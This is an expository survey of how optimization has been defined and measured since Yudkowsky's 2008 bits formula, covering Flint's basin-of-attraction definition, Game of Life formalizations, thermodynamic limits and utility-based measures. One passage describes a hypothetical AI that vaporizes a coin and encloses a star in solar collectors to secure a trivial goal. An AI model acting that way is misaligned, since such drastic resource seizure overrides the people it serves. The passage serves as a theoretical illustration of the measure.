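# Formal definitions and measures of optimization since Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal

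## What Yudkowsky's 2008 measure says and what it leaves open

In everyday use, optimization means making something as good as possible by some standard. Computer scientists give the word an exact meaning for programs. An optimization problem consists of a function to minimize or maximize and a set of candidates to search, and an optimization algorithm is a program that outputs the best candidate or something close to it. Nobody has written down such a function for a growing tree or a person building a house, yet both seem to be doing the same kind of thing as the algorithm. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (June 2020) opens with a version of the question of what all three have in common and whether anyone can measure it. The paper belongs to agent foundations, the part of theoretical AI safety research that looks for mathematical descriptions of goals and agents.

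*Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently generally accepted, though people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. Dovetail's *Optimization* summarizes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states. Much of the later work builds on or disputes a measure that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in October 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post now on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

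### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that a powerful optimizer hits a small target in a large space. The calculation needs a set of outcomes, each a complete way the system under study can turn out, and an ordering that ranks them from worse to better. The ordering allows ties and doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, including that one, and divides by the total number of outcomes. This fraction is the probability that an outcome drawn uniformly at random would rank at least as high as the one reached.

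These fractions are often absurdly small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book, Yudkowsky remarks, would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore takes minus the base-two logarithm of the fraction and calls the result optimization power, in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes and the process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit, so the best outcome would get 3 bits and the worst would get 0. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the result, the optimization power is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

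Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, and usually they are not. Someone who wants a high total from two dice and throws a 12 has reached the best of eleven possible totals, which by counting is worth 3.5 bits. But fair dice show 12 only once in 36 throws, and 5.2 bits is the more sensible figure. Yudkowsky allows for this with a prior measure that describes "the unoptimized probabilities". Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (May 2023) write the general version out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They use a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the optimization did not take place:

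OP(x) = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

Two bits now means the baseline probability of doing this well was one quarter. Counting outcomes is the special case in which all outcomes are equally likely under the baseline.

The number depends on a set of outcomes, an ordering and a baseline, none of which the formula supplies. Most of the objections since 2008 concern the choice of one of these. Yudkowsky never expected people to compute exact values for real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal, just as exact Bayesian updating is an ideal for reasoning.

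Yudkowsky also relates the measure to entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. In the example above, narrowing the possibilities from all eight outcomes to the top two therefore lowers the entropy by 2 bits, which equals the optimization power. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total physical entropy cannot fall. Yudkowsky explains how the world can still improve with the example of a switch that determines whether the world survives and whose setting nobody knows. Forcing the switch into the safe position removes one bit of entropy from it, and that bit must go elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. The world has still improved according to an ordering that ranks outcomes by the switch and ignores the photon.

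### Trouble with the ordering and the outcomes

An ordering chosen after the event can make anything look like optimization. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then supposes a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence, the mind has exerted 30 bits of optimization by the formula. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what one observes. In the coin example it does not, because specifying the desired sequence takes the same 30 bits as reporting the flips. Dovetail lists the same puzzle among the difficult cases in *Defining optimization* and does not consider it a serious threat, though a good definition would have to resolve it.

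A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a harder case by comparing two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, neighbouring bits must match, so only two strings work, all zeros or all ones, and a solution is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings do that, so a song is worth fewer bits, even though it is hard to produce and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that a string of identical bits is harder to hit than a song for anyone who can only try strings at random. People find it easy because they immediately see a short program that prints it. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and for this string it is tiny. Yudkowsky calls what the commenter had in mind impressiveness, a more complicated notion that he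 says should be constructed out of optimization power.

The reply is consistent, but it means the bits no longer measure how hard a task is for any actual searcher. They don't measure effort either. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star in solar collectors to power an endless check that the coin is gone.

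In June 2012, LessWrong writer Stuart Armstrong went through the measure's weaknesses. The measure depends on what a system achieves in its actual circumstances, so an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Armstrong accepts this because the aim is to know how powerful a system is, not how powerful it might have been elsewhere. The measure's dependence on goals is more troubling. A system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet gets more bits than the same system would if it wanted to compose the sonnet while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy, which it has little hope of doing. But the system with the Andromeda goal is plausibly more dangerous.

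Another problem is that the score depends on the set of possible outcomes, as Armstrong shows with an example based on a point by Tim Tyler. An agent that prefers smaller numbers has to print a non-negative whole number, and it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, the agent has picked the best of ten billion outcomes and scores 33 bits. If the printer can handle twenty digits, the agent scores 66 bits for the same easy action, only because more numbers worse than 0 were possible.

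Armstrong's remaining objection concerns gambles and relies on a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much better one is than another, not only which is better. (Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.) Take eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, with utilities 0 to 7. Reaching X4 counts as 1 bit of optimization, X6 as 2 and X7 as 3. Suppose the system achieves an even chance of X4 or X7. If optimization power behaved like entropy, we would average the two figures and add one bit for the uncertainty. The gamble would then count as 3 bits, the same as a certain X7, which cannot be right. Without the extra bit, it counts as 2, the same as X6. But if the utility of X7 rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than X6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes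 vastly better than the gamble. The order of the eight states, and hence every figure in bits, stays the same throughout, so no average of bits can reflect these changes.

One could instead count every possible gamble as an outcome and spread the baseline probability evenly over all of them. Getting X7 for certain is then a single point among infinitely many, so its baseline probability is zero and its optimization power is infinite. Armstrong concludes that one has to fix the set of outcomes at the start, including any gambles the system could bring about, and finds this awkward for a Bayesian, who sees a gamble as only uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

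### What would have happened otherwise

The baseline has caused the longest argument of any input. Armstrong noticed in 2012 that a full description of a final state of the world includes whether the optimizer exists. The baseline therefore covers worlds without the optimizer, while the outcome reached is a world that contains it. Comparing them requires treating some world with the optimizer and some world without it as otherwise the same, and it is unclear what that means when the optimizer may have changed nearly everything.

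In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (November 2012), Alex Altair asks whether removing the optimizer means that its matter is gone or that it is there but inactive, and if inactive, what counts as doing nothing. Altair writes that one can just about imagine an answer for an AI in a box, but that it is harder for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise, such as by treating every signal that an AI could send down its network cable as equally likely. The reply was that noise is not neutral, because a car with random controls jerks about and hits things, whereas a car with no abilities stays where it is. A driver who keeps the car parked therefore earns some bits if the baseline is the car with random controls, but none if it is the car with no abilities.

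The argument resumed in May 2023 in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where Garrett Baker objected that a baseline makes optimization depend on what the observer knows. The better an observer understands an agent's inner workings, the less surprising its results are, and "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". An optimization algorithm would stop counting as an optimizer if the programmer who wrote it knew where it would end up. Baker compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis that there is an atom predicts the world, which would be a poor start for atomic theory.

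Another participant replied that Baker had misunderstood what the surprise refers to. It is how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization process were present, so knowing that there is an optimizer does not change the answer. The same participant also distinguished the definition of optimization from its measure, saying that a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering and that the bits measure how much it does so, just as length measures objects but does not define them.

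A room-tidying robot illustrates the reply. Suppose its builder thinks the room has only a 1/2048 probability of ending up tidy without the robot. If the robot goes in and the room ends up tidy, the measure gives −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits. The figure is still 11 if the builder was quite sure the robot would succeed. Greater confidence that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy raises the figure, so a probability of 1/4096 would give 12 bits. Anyone who distrusts claims about what would have happened without the robot can test them by setting up the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once.

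This answers Baker's original objection, since complete knowledge of the optimizer does not reduce the bits to zero, but the result still depends on the observer. The 1/2048 is the builder's belief, and a housemate who thinks the room would have been tidy half the time anyway gives the same robot 1 bit. The experiment replaces belief with observed frequencies, but the experimenter still has to choose whether to replace the robot with nothing, a robot with its power off, or a robot with random motor commands, and the measure does not specify how to choose.

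The bits alone also can't establish whether an outcome is evidence of an optimizer, though Yudkowsky holds that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of one. They give only the probability of doing this well without an optimizer, and a commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that the probability with one matters just as much. If any optimizer that might be around would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

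A commenter raised the other main objection of 2023 with an example of two buttons. One produces the best possible world by your own standards, and the other produces a taco. The commenter argued that the buttons are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization power. Similarly, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score may depend mostly on the surroundings. The large difference between the buttons arises if the baseline spreads its probability over all possible worlds. If the baseline is instead a coin toss between the two buttons, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores zero. The commenter saw that a suitable baseline might fix the measure, but thought that finding it was then the whole problem, because a baseline that makes tacos rare in deserts already contains the facts about difficulty that the measure was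 meant to capture.

The same commenter found it strange that an apparent fact about the world should depend on probabilities, which are subjective. One participant responded by looking for a quantity that doesn't involve them, and suggested that objective optimization might mean lowering the Kolmogorov complexity of a system's state. An ice cube, for example, has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about either. The participant was still working through the mathematics.

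### Optimization as a viewpoint

Yudkowsky has since made his definition of optimization depend more on the observer. Until recently, LessWrong's reference entry *Optimization* described optimization as any process that systematically comes up with better solutions than the ones before. In the May 2026 restatement of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls it a viewpoint that people take on a process when they can easily predict properties of the outcome by supposing that something has forced the outcome towards a target.

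Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, can predict with confidence that it will win but can hardly predict its next move. The best way to predict where a ball on a complicated mountainside will end up is to follow it downhill step by step until it gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball avoids pits and takes a fast route to the bottom would lead to a wrong prediction. Yudkowsky therefore ranks Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball, which Flint would count as an optimizing system. He does so even though one could in principle know Stockfish in more detail than the ball.

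*Measuring Optimization Power* already contained most of this as a qualification. Yudkowsky wrote there that talk of optimization is justified only where no better description avoids it, and that a sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as moving parts without mentioning what the human wants. Baker's conclusion is nearly true for such a mind, which would have no use for the word "optimizer". Yudkowsky keeps the 2008 formula, which gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result. The formula still assumes that no optimization process is present, and he gives no rule for working out what would happen without one.

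## Flint's definition: systems that reach a target despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that, on its own, tends to move to one of a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency when something disturbs it. The system includes whatever does the optimizing, so Flint does not need to ask what would have happened without a separate optimizer.

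A configuration is one complete arrangement of the system. For a ball in a valley, the basin contains every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set contains the low points. A push changes the ball's route, but the ball still ends up at the bottom. Flint's example with people is a sealed chamber that holds builders, food, power, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone removes some walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day. If someone scrambles the atoms until no builders are left, the system has left its basin and no house gets built. The target set can contain many configurations. For example, a tree that loses a branch grows into a different full-sized tree than it otherwise would have, but both are in the target set.

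Flint's definition differs from Yudkowsky's 2008 measure because it doesn't divide the system into an optimizer and what it acts on, and because it looks at robustness rather than how improbable the result is. To test the room-tidying robot, one would mess up the room again halfway through and see whether it still ends up tidy. The tester doesn't have to estimate how likely the room was to end up tidy without the robot, but does have to decide which disturbances to try, where the system ends and when a target set counts as small.

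### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large. The ball in the valley still reaches the bottom after changes to its position and speed, but it stops rolling if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier in its way. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the valley with the robot is more robust. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees.

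Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase scores high because the robot is clearly the part that optimizes. The system also tolerates large disturbances to the vase but only small ones to the robot's circuits. A tree scores low because even its DNA is hard to single out as the optimizer, since every cell has a copy and a copy does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree. One commenter doubted that fragility in the optimizing part is a reliable sign of an optimizer, since a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

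A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells makes the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change makes the ball roll to a new place. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

### The square root of two

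Flint's most exact example is a short program that finds √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². At each step it computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from its estimate x. Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and after roughly 1,300 steps the program stops within a billionth of √2. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 while the program is running, the next estimates are 6.08 and 5.23, and the program still reaches √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed this way.

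The algorithm fails for initial estimates above √502, or about 22.4, although Flint writes that the initial estimate can be "any number whatsoever". One step turns x into x(1.008 − 0.004x²). The factor in parentheses is zero at x = √252, or about 15.9, and negative above that, so the estimate changes sign. At x = √502 the factor reaches −1, and above that each estimate is larger in size than the one before.

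| Starting estimate | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | at 0, where the slope is zero |
| between 0 and about 15.9 | at √2 |
| from about 15.9 to 21.0 | at −√2 |
| from about 21.0 to 22.4 | at √2 or −√2, in alternating and ever narrower bands |
| above about 22.4 | nowhere: the estimates grow without limit |

Starting from 20, for example, the program jumps to −11.84 and then settles at −√2. Negative starting points mirror positive ones, so −1 also leads to −√2. The program is still an optimizing system by Flint's definition, which requires only that the basin be larger than the target. But the basin is much smaller than Flint supposed, and it depends on the step size.

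The posted code also doesn't always give exactly the same answer. It stops once the slope is below a hundred-millionth, so estimates approaching from below and above stop on either side of √2, about a billionth apart. Flint pointed out that the code could run longer, and conceded to a commenter that most numerical algorithms aren't perfectly stable in the last digit.

### Is this only an attractor?

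In a review on the page of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy objects that Flint has redefined the attractor. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change by fixed rules, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends from many starting points. Flint acknowledges the connection. Kosoy adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant. The basin is by definition the set of states from which the system goes to the target, so the system will still go there if a disturbance leaves it inside the basin.

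The square-root program shows when this holds. Overwriting the estimate with 10 leaves it in the basin, as Kosoy would expect. Now suppose someone changes the step size from 0.001 to 0.2 while the estimate is 1.4. The estimate is still well inside the old basin, but near √2 each step now overshoots and more than doubles the error. If a configuration is only the value of the estimate, Kosoy's argument fails, because the disturbance changed the update rule, not the state. Flint, however, insists that the configuration is the whole physical computer. The step size is then part of the state, and changing it takes the computer out of the basin, so on Flint's reading Kosoy is right about any single disturbance.

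Repeated disturbances can keep the program from finishing even if none of them pushes the estimate out of the basin. This happens, for example, if someone resets the estimate to 10 every few steps.

Kosoy's argument also shifts all the difficulty to the shape of the basin. A system can be known to be in its basin without anyone knowing how far it is from the edge. The Santa Fe Institute describes an argument by the physicist Yuanzhao Zhang and the mathematician Steven Strogatz that, in systems with many dimensions and several attractors, basins should look like octopuses, with long tentacles. Even the one-variable square-root program has a basin made up of separate bands.

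In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail accepts the comparison with attractors. It counts them as optimizers, though boring ones, and considers agents more interesting. Kosoy's larger complaint is that Flint's definition leaves out agents' ability to learn.

### Bottle caps, livers and billiard balls

In 2018 Daniel Filan argued against the idea that a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. His first example, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. It keeps water in a bottle, but nobody would call it an optimizer. Yudkowsky can reply that "rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any that gives it a goal. Filan therefore added the example of a liver, which is hard to describe simply. A person without a liver would earn nothing, but the liver does not optimize that person's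 bank balance.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because a water molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in, so the basin is no larger than the target set. A colleague of one reader objected that Flint had merely chosen to define the basin that way, and imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. With such a cap in a sealed room, all the water would end up in the bottle. The objection shows that the basin should be worked out from how the system behaves, but an ordinary cap is still excluded when this is done.

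Flint says of the liver example that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that there need not be an answer to which part is the optimizer, just as there is none to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly optimizes something, since it helps keep the body stable, and that the question was whether it optimizes income. Filan wanted a definition that would answer no, and Flint's doesn't. Filan had also hoped for a definition that people could check by reading a program before running it, whereas Flint's depends on which states the system moves toward.

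The bank balance raises another problem, because no final amount counts as reaching the target. A commenter gave a clearer case, the goal of travelling as fast as possible, and suggested replacing the target set with a utility function. Flint was wary of the familiar problem that an ordering can be chosen to fit the result.

Whether a system counts as optimizing under Flint's definition can depend on the choice of target set. Flint denies that bouncing billiard balls are an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. This holds if the target is a particular configuration, but not if it is every configuration in which all the balls are still. Friction brings the balls to rest however they start, and a nudge only delays this. The motionless configurations are also a tiny fraction of all possible configurations, most of which involve motion. Flint allows a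 tree to end up in any of many full-grown shapes, and the definition gives no reason to treat the balls differently.

Flint also says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. But later in the essay, Flint uses a satellite in orbit to illustrate a limit cycle, which is a kind of attractor. The first claim is correct, because an orbit without friction repeats but doesn't draw in neighbouring orbits as a limit cycle does.

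The universe as a whole tends towards maximum entropy, the state of greatest disorder. Flint says it is not an optimizing system, or at most an extremely weak one, because almost all possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin of attraction.

### Attempts to make the definition exact

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define Flint's terms precisely in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (October 2021). The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is an infinite grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Nothing in the rules separates an agent from its surroundings, so Krakovna and Kumar represent both as patterns of cells. They insert a pattern p into a context c, the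 rest of the board, and let the game run:

p is robust for a target set P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the board with p inserted eventually reaches a state in P.

The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this is true. Disturbances are part of the starting board. For example, a context may contain a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) on course to hit p a hundred steps later.

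The classifications match Flint's. A block of four live cells is like the bottle cap, since it persists but does not recover from damage. A glider is like the satellite. An "eater", which destroys gliders that run into it and then regains its shape, is like the ball in the valley, because many boards with approaching gliders all end with only the eater.

A pattern is retargetable if small changes make it robust for other targets. Rotating a glider gun sends its gliders to another quarter of the board, and a pattern that works as a computer will compute something else if its input changes. But a context that overwrites this input also changes the target. Krakovna and Kumar therefore suspect a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability, but leave open how strong it is.

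They considered measuring the size of a target set by counting its states, counting live cells or using Kolmogorov complexity, but found no clearly correct choice. A commenter on Flint's essay had noticed the same problem. A program that sets a variable to zero looks like a stronger optimizer the more digits the variable can hold, much like Armstrong's agent that prints a 0.

An early version of the Game of Life post also compared death on the board to rising entropy and treated it as optimization. A commenter objected that death and disorder each cover too many states to be a small target. The reply was that the target was only the completely empty board, a single state. Krakovna and Kumar then realized that a few stray cells die out beside any finite pattern just as they do on an empty board. Every finite pattern would have qualified, so they dropped the example.

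In 2022 and 2023, J Bostock tried to measure how much one part of a system, A, optimizes another part, B. Bostock changes one variable in B slightly and traces the effect through the causal network, once with A free to respond and once with A behaving as if nothing had changed. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two later effects. For very small changes, the ratio is between partial derivatives. In a simulated room, a thermostat shrinks a deviation about 25,000-fold over 1,000 steps, while without its response the deviation stays the same size. Doubling the thermostat's strength roughly doubles the measure. The measure needs no probabilities, but it is local. In the Lorenz system, three linked equations best known for chaos, Bostock found it can be negative even where the whole system is settling into a stable equilibrium.

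### Where the lost information goes

Read literally, Flint's definition has no examples. It is about closed systems and arrangements of atoms, and it requires a basin of states to evolve into a smaller target set. The laws that govern the motion of particles are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system never turn into the same state. A trillion exact states in a basin will still be a trillion different states at any later time, too many to fit into the smaller set. One commenter gave the example of a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores, where a mushroom grows and the atoms have more possible arrangements than before.

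Systems seem to converge because people ignore most of the detail. When the ball stops at the bottom of the valley, friction has warmed the ground, and the exact motions of the molecules still depend on where the ball started. Flint treats the second law of thermodynamics mainly as a source of eventual decay, and suggests either supplying power from outside or judging the system only up to some time. A time limit doesn't help here, because the trillion states are distinct at every moment. Outside power can help, but then the system is no longer closed.

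This difficulty does not appear in the Game of Life because its rules are not reversible and an eater destroys information. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, December 2022) proposes using reversible rules instead. A reversible world with finitely many states repeats a cycle, visiting each state in it equally often, so nothing stays at its target forever. Dovetail therefore suggests that optimization may be a temporary property.

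In December 2025, Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, explained how optimization is still possible. A subsystem can lose entropy as long as the total does not fall. One way is to release heat, as in Yudkowsky's example of forcing a switch with 1 bit of entropy into its safe position. An agent can also record the switch's old position in a blank memory cell as it sets the switch. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door, works this way. A one-way bottle cap would have to do something similar or give off heat. Finally, if the agent's memory already holds a copy of the switch's position, the agent can check the copy and flip the switch if it reads "unsafe".

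| How the switch loses its bit | Switch | Agent's memory | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing heat | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → at least 1 | 1 → at least 1 |
| Filling the memory | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Using information already shared | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

In the last row, the total starts at 1 bit rather than 2 because the switch and the memory hold the same bit. In general, the joint entropy of the agent and subsystem is the sum of their entropies minus their mutual information, the number of bits of information each gives about the other. Erasing the subsystem's copy of the shared bits lowers the subsystem's entropy by that amount and leaves the joint entropy unchanged. The process is reversible because the memory still records where the switch was.

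These figures depend on somebody's probabilities. Daniel C objects that the demon's free memory limits how much more sorting it can do, and that an onlooker's beliefs should not change this limit. Daniel C replaces the entropy of a probability distribution with the Kolmogorov complexity of the actual state, after grouping the exact states into coarser ones and describing each coarse state as a string of bits. Suppose the demon has filled a million memory cells with alternating zeros and ones. An onlooker who thought every combination of zeros and ones equally likely would count a million bits of entropy. But a very short program prints the pattern, so the demon can store the program instead and get nearly all its memory back. It cannot do this if the cells hold a string with no pattern.

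Compression helps with all three methods. It reduces waste heat if the agent compresses the information before the information mixes with the surroundings, and it reduces the memory or prior knowledge the agent needs. It also explains why entropy seemed to depend on the observer. Someone who learns what is in the demon's memory has a physical record of it in their own brain, and could use that record to help clear the demon's memory.

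The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, though Daniel C cites an argument that the difference is small for realistic computers. Someone also has to decide how to group the exact states. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the demon may not be able to find out how much memory it could free. A gas squeezed into one corner of a room has low complexity whether or not that was anyone's goal.

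## Measuring optimization with orderings and with utility functions

Alex Altair returned to the subject in the spring of 2023 with four unfinished drafts, all posted within a week. In these drafts, optimization occurs when the state of a system moves up an ordering over time. The ordering doesn't have to be anyone's preference. A space probe that lands on the side of a crater and rolls to the bottom moves up the ordering in which lower is better. Altair defines the absolute optimization of a state x as

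log₂ (1 ÷ probability of a state that ranks at least as high as x)

This is Yudkowsky's formula, with whatever probabilities the observer wants to measure against. Relative optimization is the absolute optimization of a later state minus that of an earlier one, so it is positive when the system moves up, negative when it moves down and zero when it stays level. Suppose the states are the results of three fair coin flips, and more heads is better:

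| Heads | Probability of at least this many | Absolute optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 7/8 | about 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

Turning over one tail therefore adds 0.19 bits if all three coins show tails, 0.81 bits if two do, and 2 bits if only one does.

*Draft: The optimization toolbox* (March 2023) builds further measures from these two. Some systems move up an ordering by default, so Altair takes a trajectory's relative optimization, subtracts the average over many starting states, and calls the result counterfactual optimization. If states typically rise by 2 bits in an hour and this one rises by 5, its counterfactual optimization is 3 bits. Altair thought this would help with cases like the bottle cap. A commenter replied that the trouble with the bottle cap is its lack of robustness.

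To measure robustness, Altair suggests taking a glider gun in the Game of Life, flipping one cell at a time, running the board for 1,000 steps after each flip and counting the gliders. Altair expected most flips to make no difference or to destroy nearly all the output, but had not run the test. The same procedure could locate an optimizer by identifying the cells that the optimization needs. However, it could also pick out an empty cell that is hardly part of the optimizer, because flipping that cell might create a pattern that travels to the gun and destroys it. Altair would also like to reserve "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A plot of the bits over time could then show that an agent accepts worse states first in exchange for better ones later.

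### Does every trajectory optimize something?

An ordering that ranks the final state highest makes any trajectory look like strong optimization. For example, any sequence of coin flips looks strongly optimized if you suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (March 2023), Altair uses Bayes' theorem to address this problem. Suppose you think there is a one in 10,000 chance that a coin is rigged to always land heads, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. A rigged coin was certain to do this, while a fair coin had a one in 1,048,576 chance. The odds are now about 105 to 1 that the coin is rigged.

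A coin rigged to produce one particular irregular sequence of heads and tails would explain that sequence just as well. But 20 flips have 1,048,576 possible sequences, and there was no reason beforehand to favour this one. If the chance that a coin is rigged to produce some fixed sequence is one in 10,000, and that chance is divided equally among the sequences, each gets about one in ten billion. Seeing the irregular sequence therefore doesn't change the odds that the coin is rigged. Altair generalizes this by taking all programs as the hypotheses and giving shorter ones more weight. A final state with low Kolmogorov complexity then counts as evidence that something other than chance produced it.

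That is a good test for non-randomness, but it doesn't single out optimization. Yudkowsky used almost the same coin in *Measuring Optimization Power* to make the opposite point, that there is no need to say a coin wants to come up heads if one can say that it always does. Altair mentions two further tests: whether the process still reaches high-ranking states in other environments, and whether it contains something like a stored criterion, sensors and actuators. Altair also points out that people who measure optimization usually have a goal in mind already, so they don't choose an ordering to fit the result.

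### What an ordering cannot compare

Mateusz Bagiński's *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (May 2024) accepts that a system can move up an ordering, and asks how to tell which of two agents moves it higher. One difficulty is that the answer can depend on when the agents are compared, since an agent that is ahead after ten steps may be behind after a hundred. Ranks can't be averaged over time because they aren't quantities. One can take the lowest, highest or median rank over time, but each choice favours a different kind of agent. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would rule out any agent that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. Altair answers that there is no need to combine states over time because only the latest state matters, but someone must still choose when to stop.

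Comparing agents with an ordering is harder when their outcomes depend on chance. Bagiński imagines one agent that has an even chance of reaching the best or the third-best state, and another that reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. An ordering would be enough to compare them if one agent were at least as likely as the other to reach every rank or better. But the first agent is more likely to reach the best state, and the second is more likely to reach at least the second best.

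Absolute optimization turns ranks into numbers, which one can average. If there are four states and all are equally likely under the baseline, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. But if the baseline probabilities, from best to worst, are 20%, 5%, 70% and 5%, the second agent averages more, at 1.98 bits to the first's 1.20. The baseline now determines how much better one state is than another. Bagiński concludes that comparing agents this way amounts to maximizing a reward, and doubts that the ordering alone is of much use.

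Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* defends orderings because theorems that assume less apply more widely, but it accepts that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize would typically require a probability measure or a utility function. Altair doesn't think this makes orderings the wrong foundation. In Altair's view, utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles, and a ball rolling into a valley doesn't make choices.

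### Attempts to count how much better

The reason to use utilities anyway is that an ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best. Yudkowsky's measure gives it log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that, with a utility function, one could rate a plan by how improbably high its expected utility (the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is among all possible plans.

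In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair wanted the measure to have the same sign as the change in expected utility. Altair also wanted a constant amount of optimization power to make expected utility grow exponentially, since optimizers can use their gains to make further gains. This led to the growth rate:

OP = rate of change of expected utility ÷ size of expected utility

Scaling all the utilities leaves this unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If expected utility rises from 10 to 11, it has grown by 10%. If 90 is added to every utility, the preferences they represent stay the same, but the rise is now from 100 to 101, or 1%. The formula is undefined at zero. Altair tried to defend a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and so cannot do anything. A commenter objected that this confuses how good the world is now with the means of improving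 it later. Another comment proposed taking the difference between the agent's expected utility and the average over all its options, then dividing by the standard deviation across those options. Scaling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change the result, but calculating it requires a list of the agent's options.

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried something closer to Yudkowsky's formula in May 2023. They measured every utility from the worst outcome, and asked what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

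OP(x) = −log₂ (Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(worst)] over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes)

Here p is the baseline and u the utility function. Scaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the result. However, the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second-worst outcome always has a share of 1 and scores 0 bits. The second best of three outcomes therefore scores 0 however good it is, and the measure fails the example that motivated it. The best outcome's score can also fall as its lead over the second best grows. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best outcome scores 0.93 bits, but with utilities of 0, 1 and 10, it scores only 0.14.

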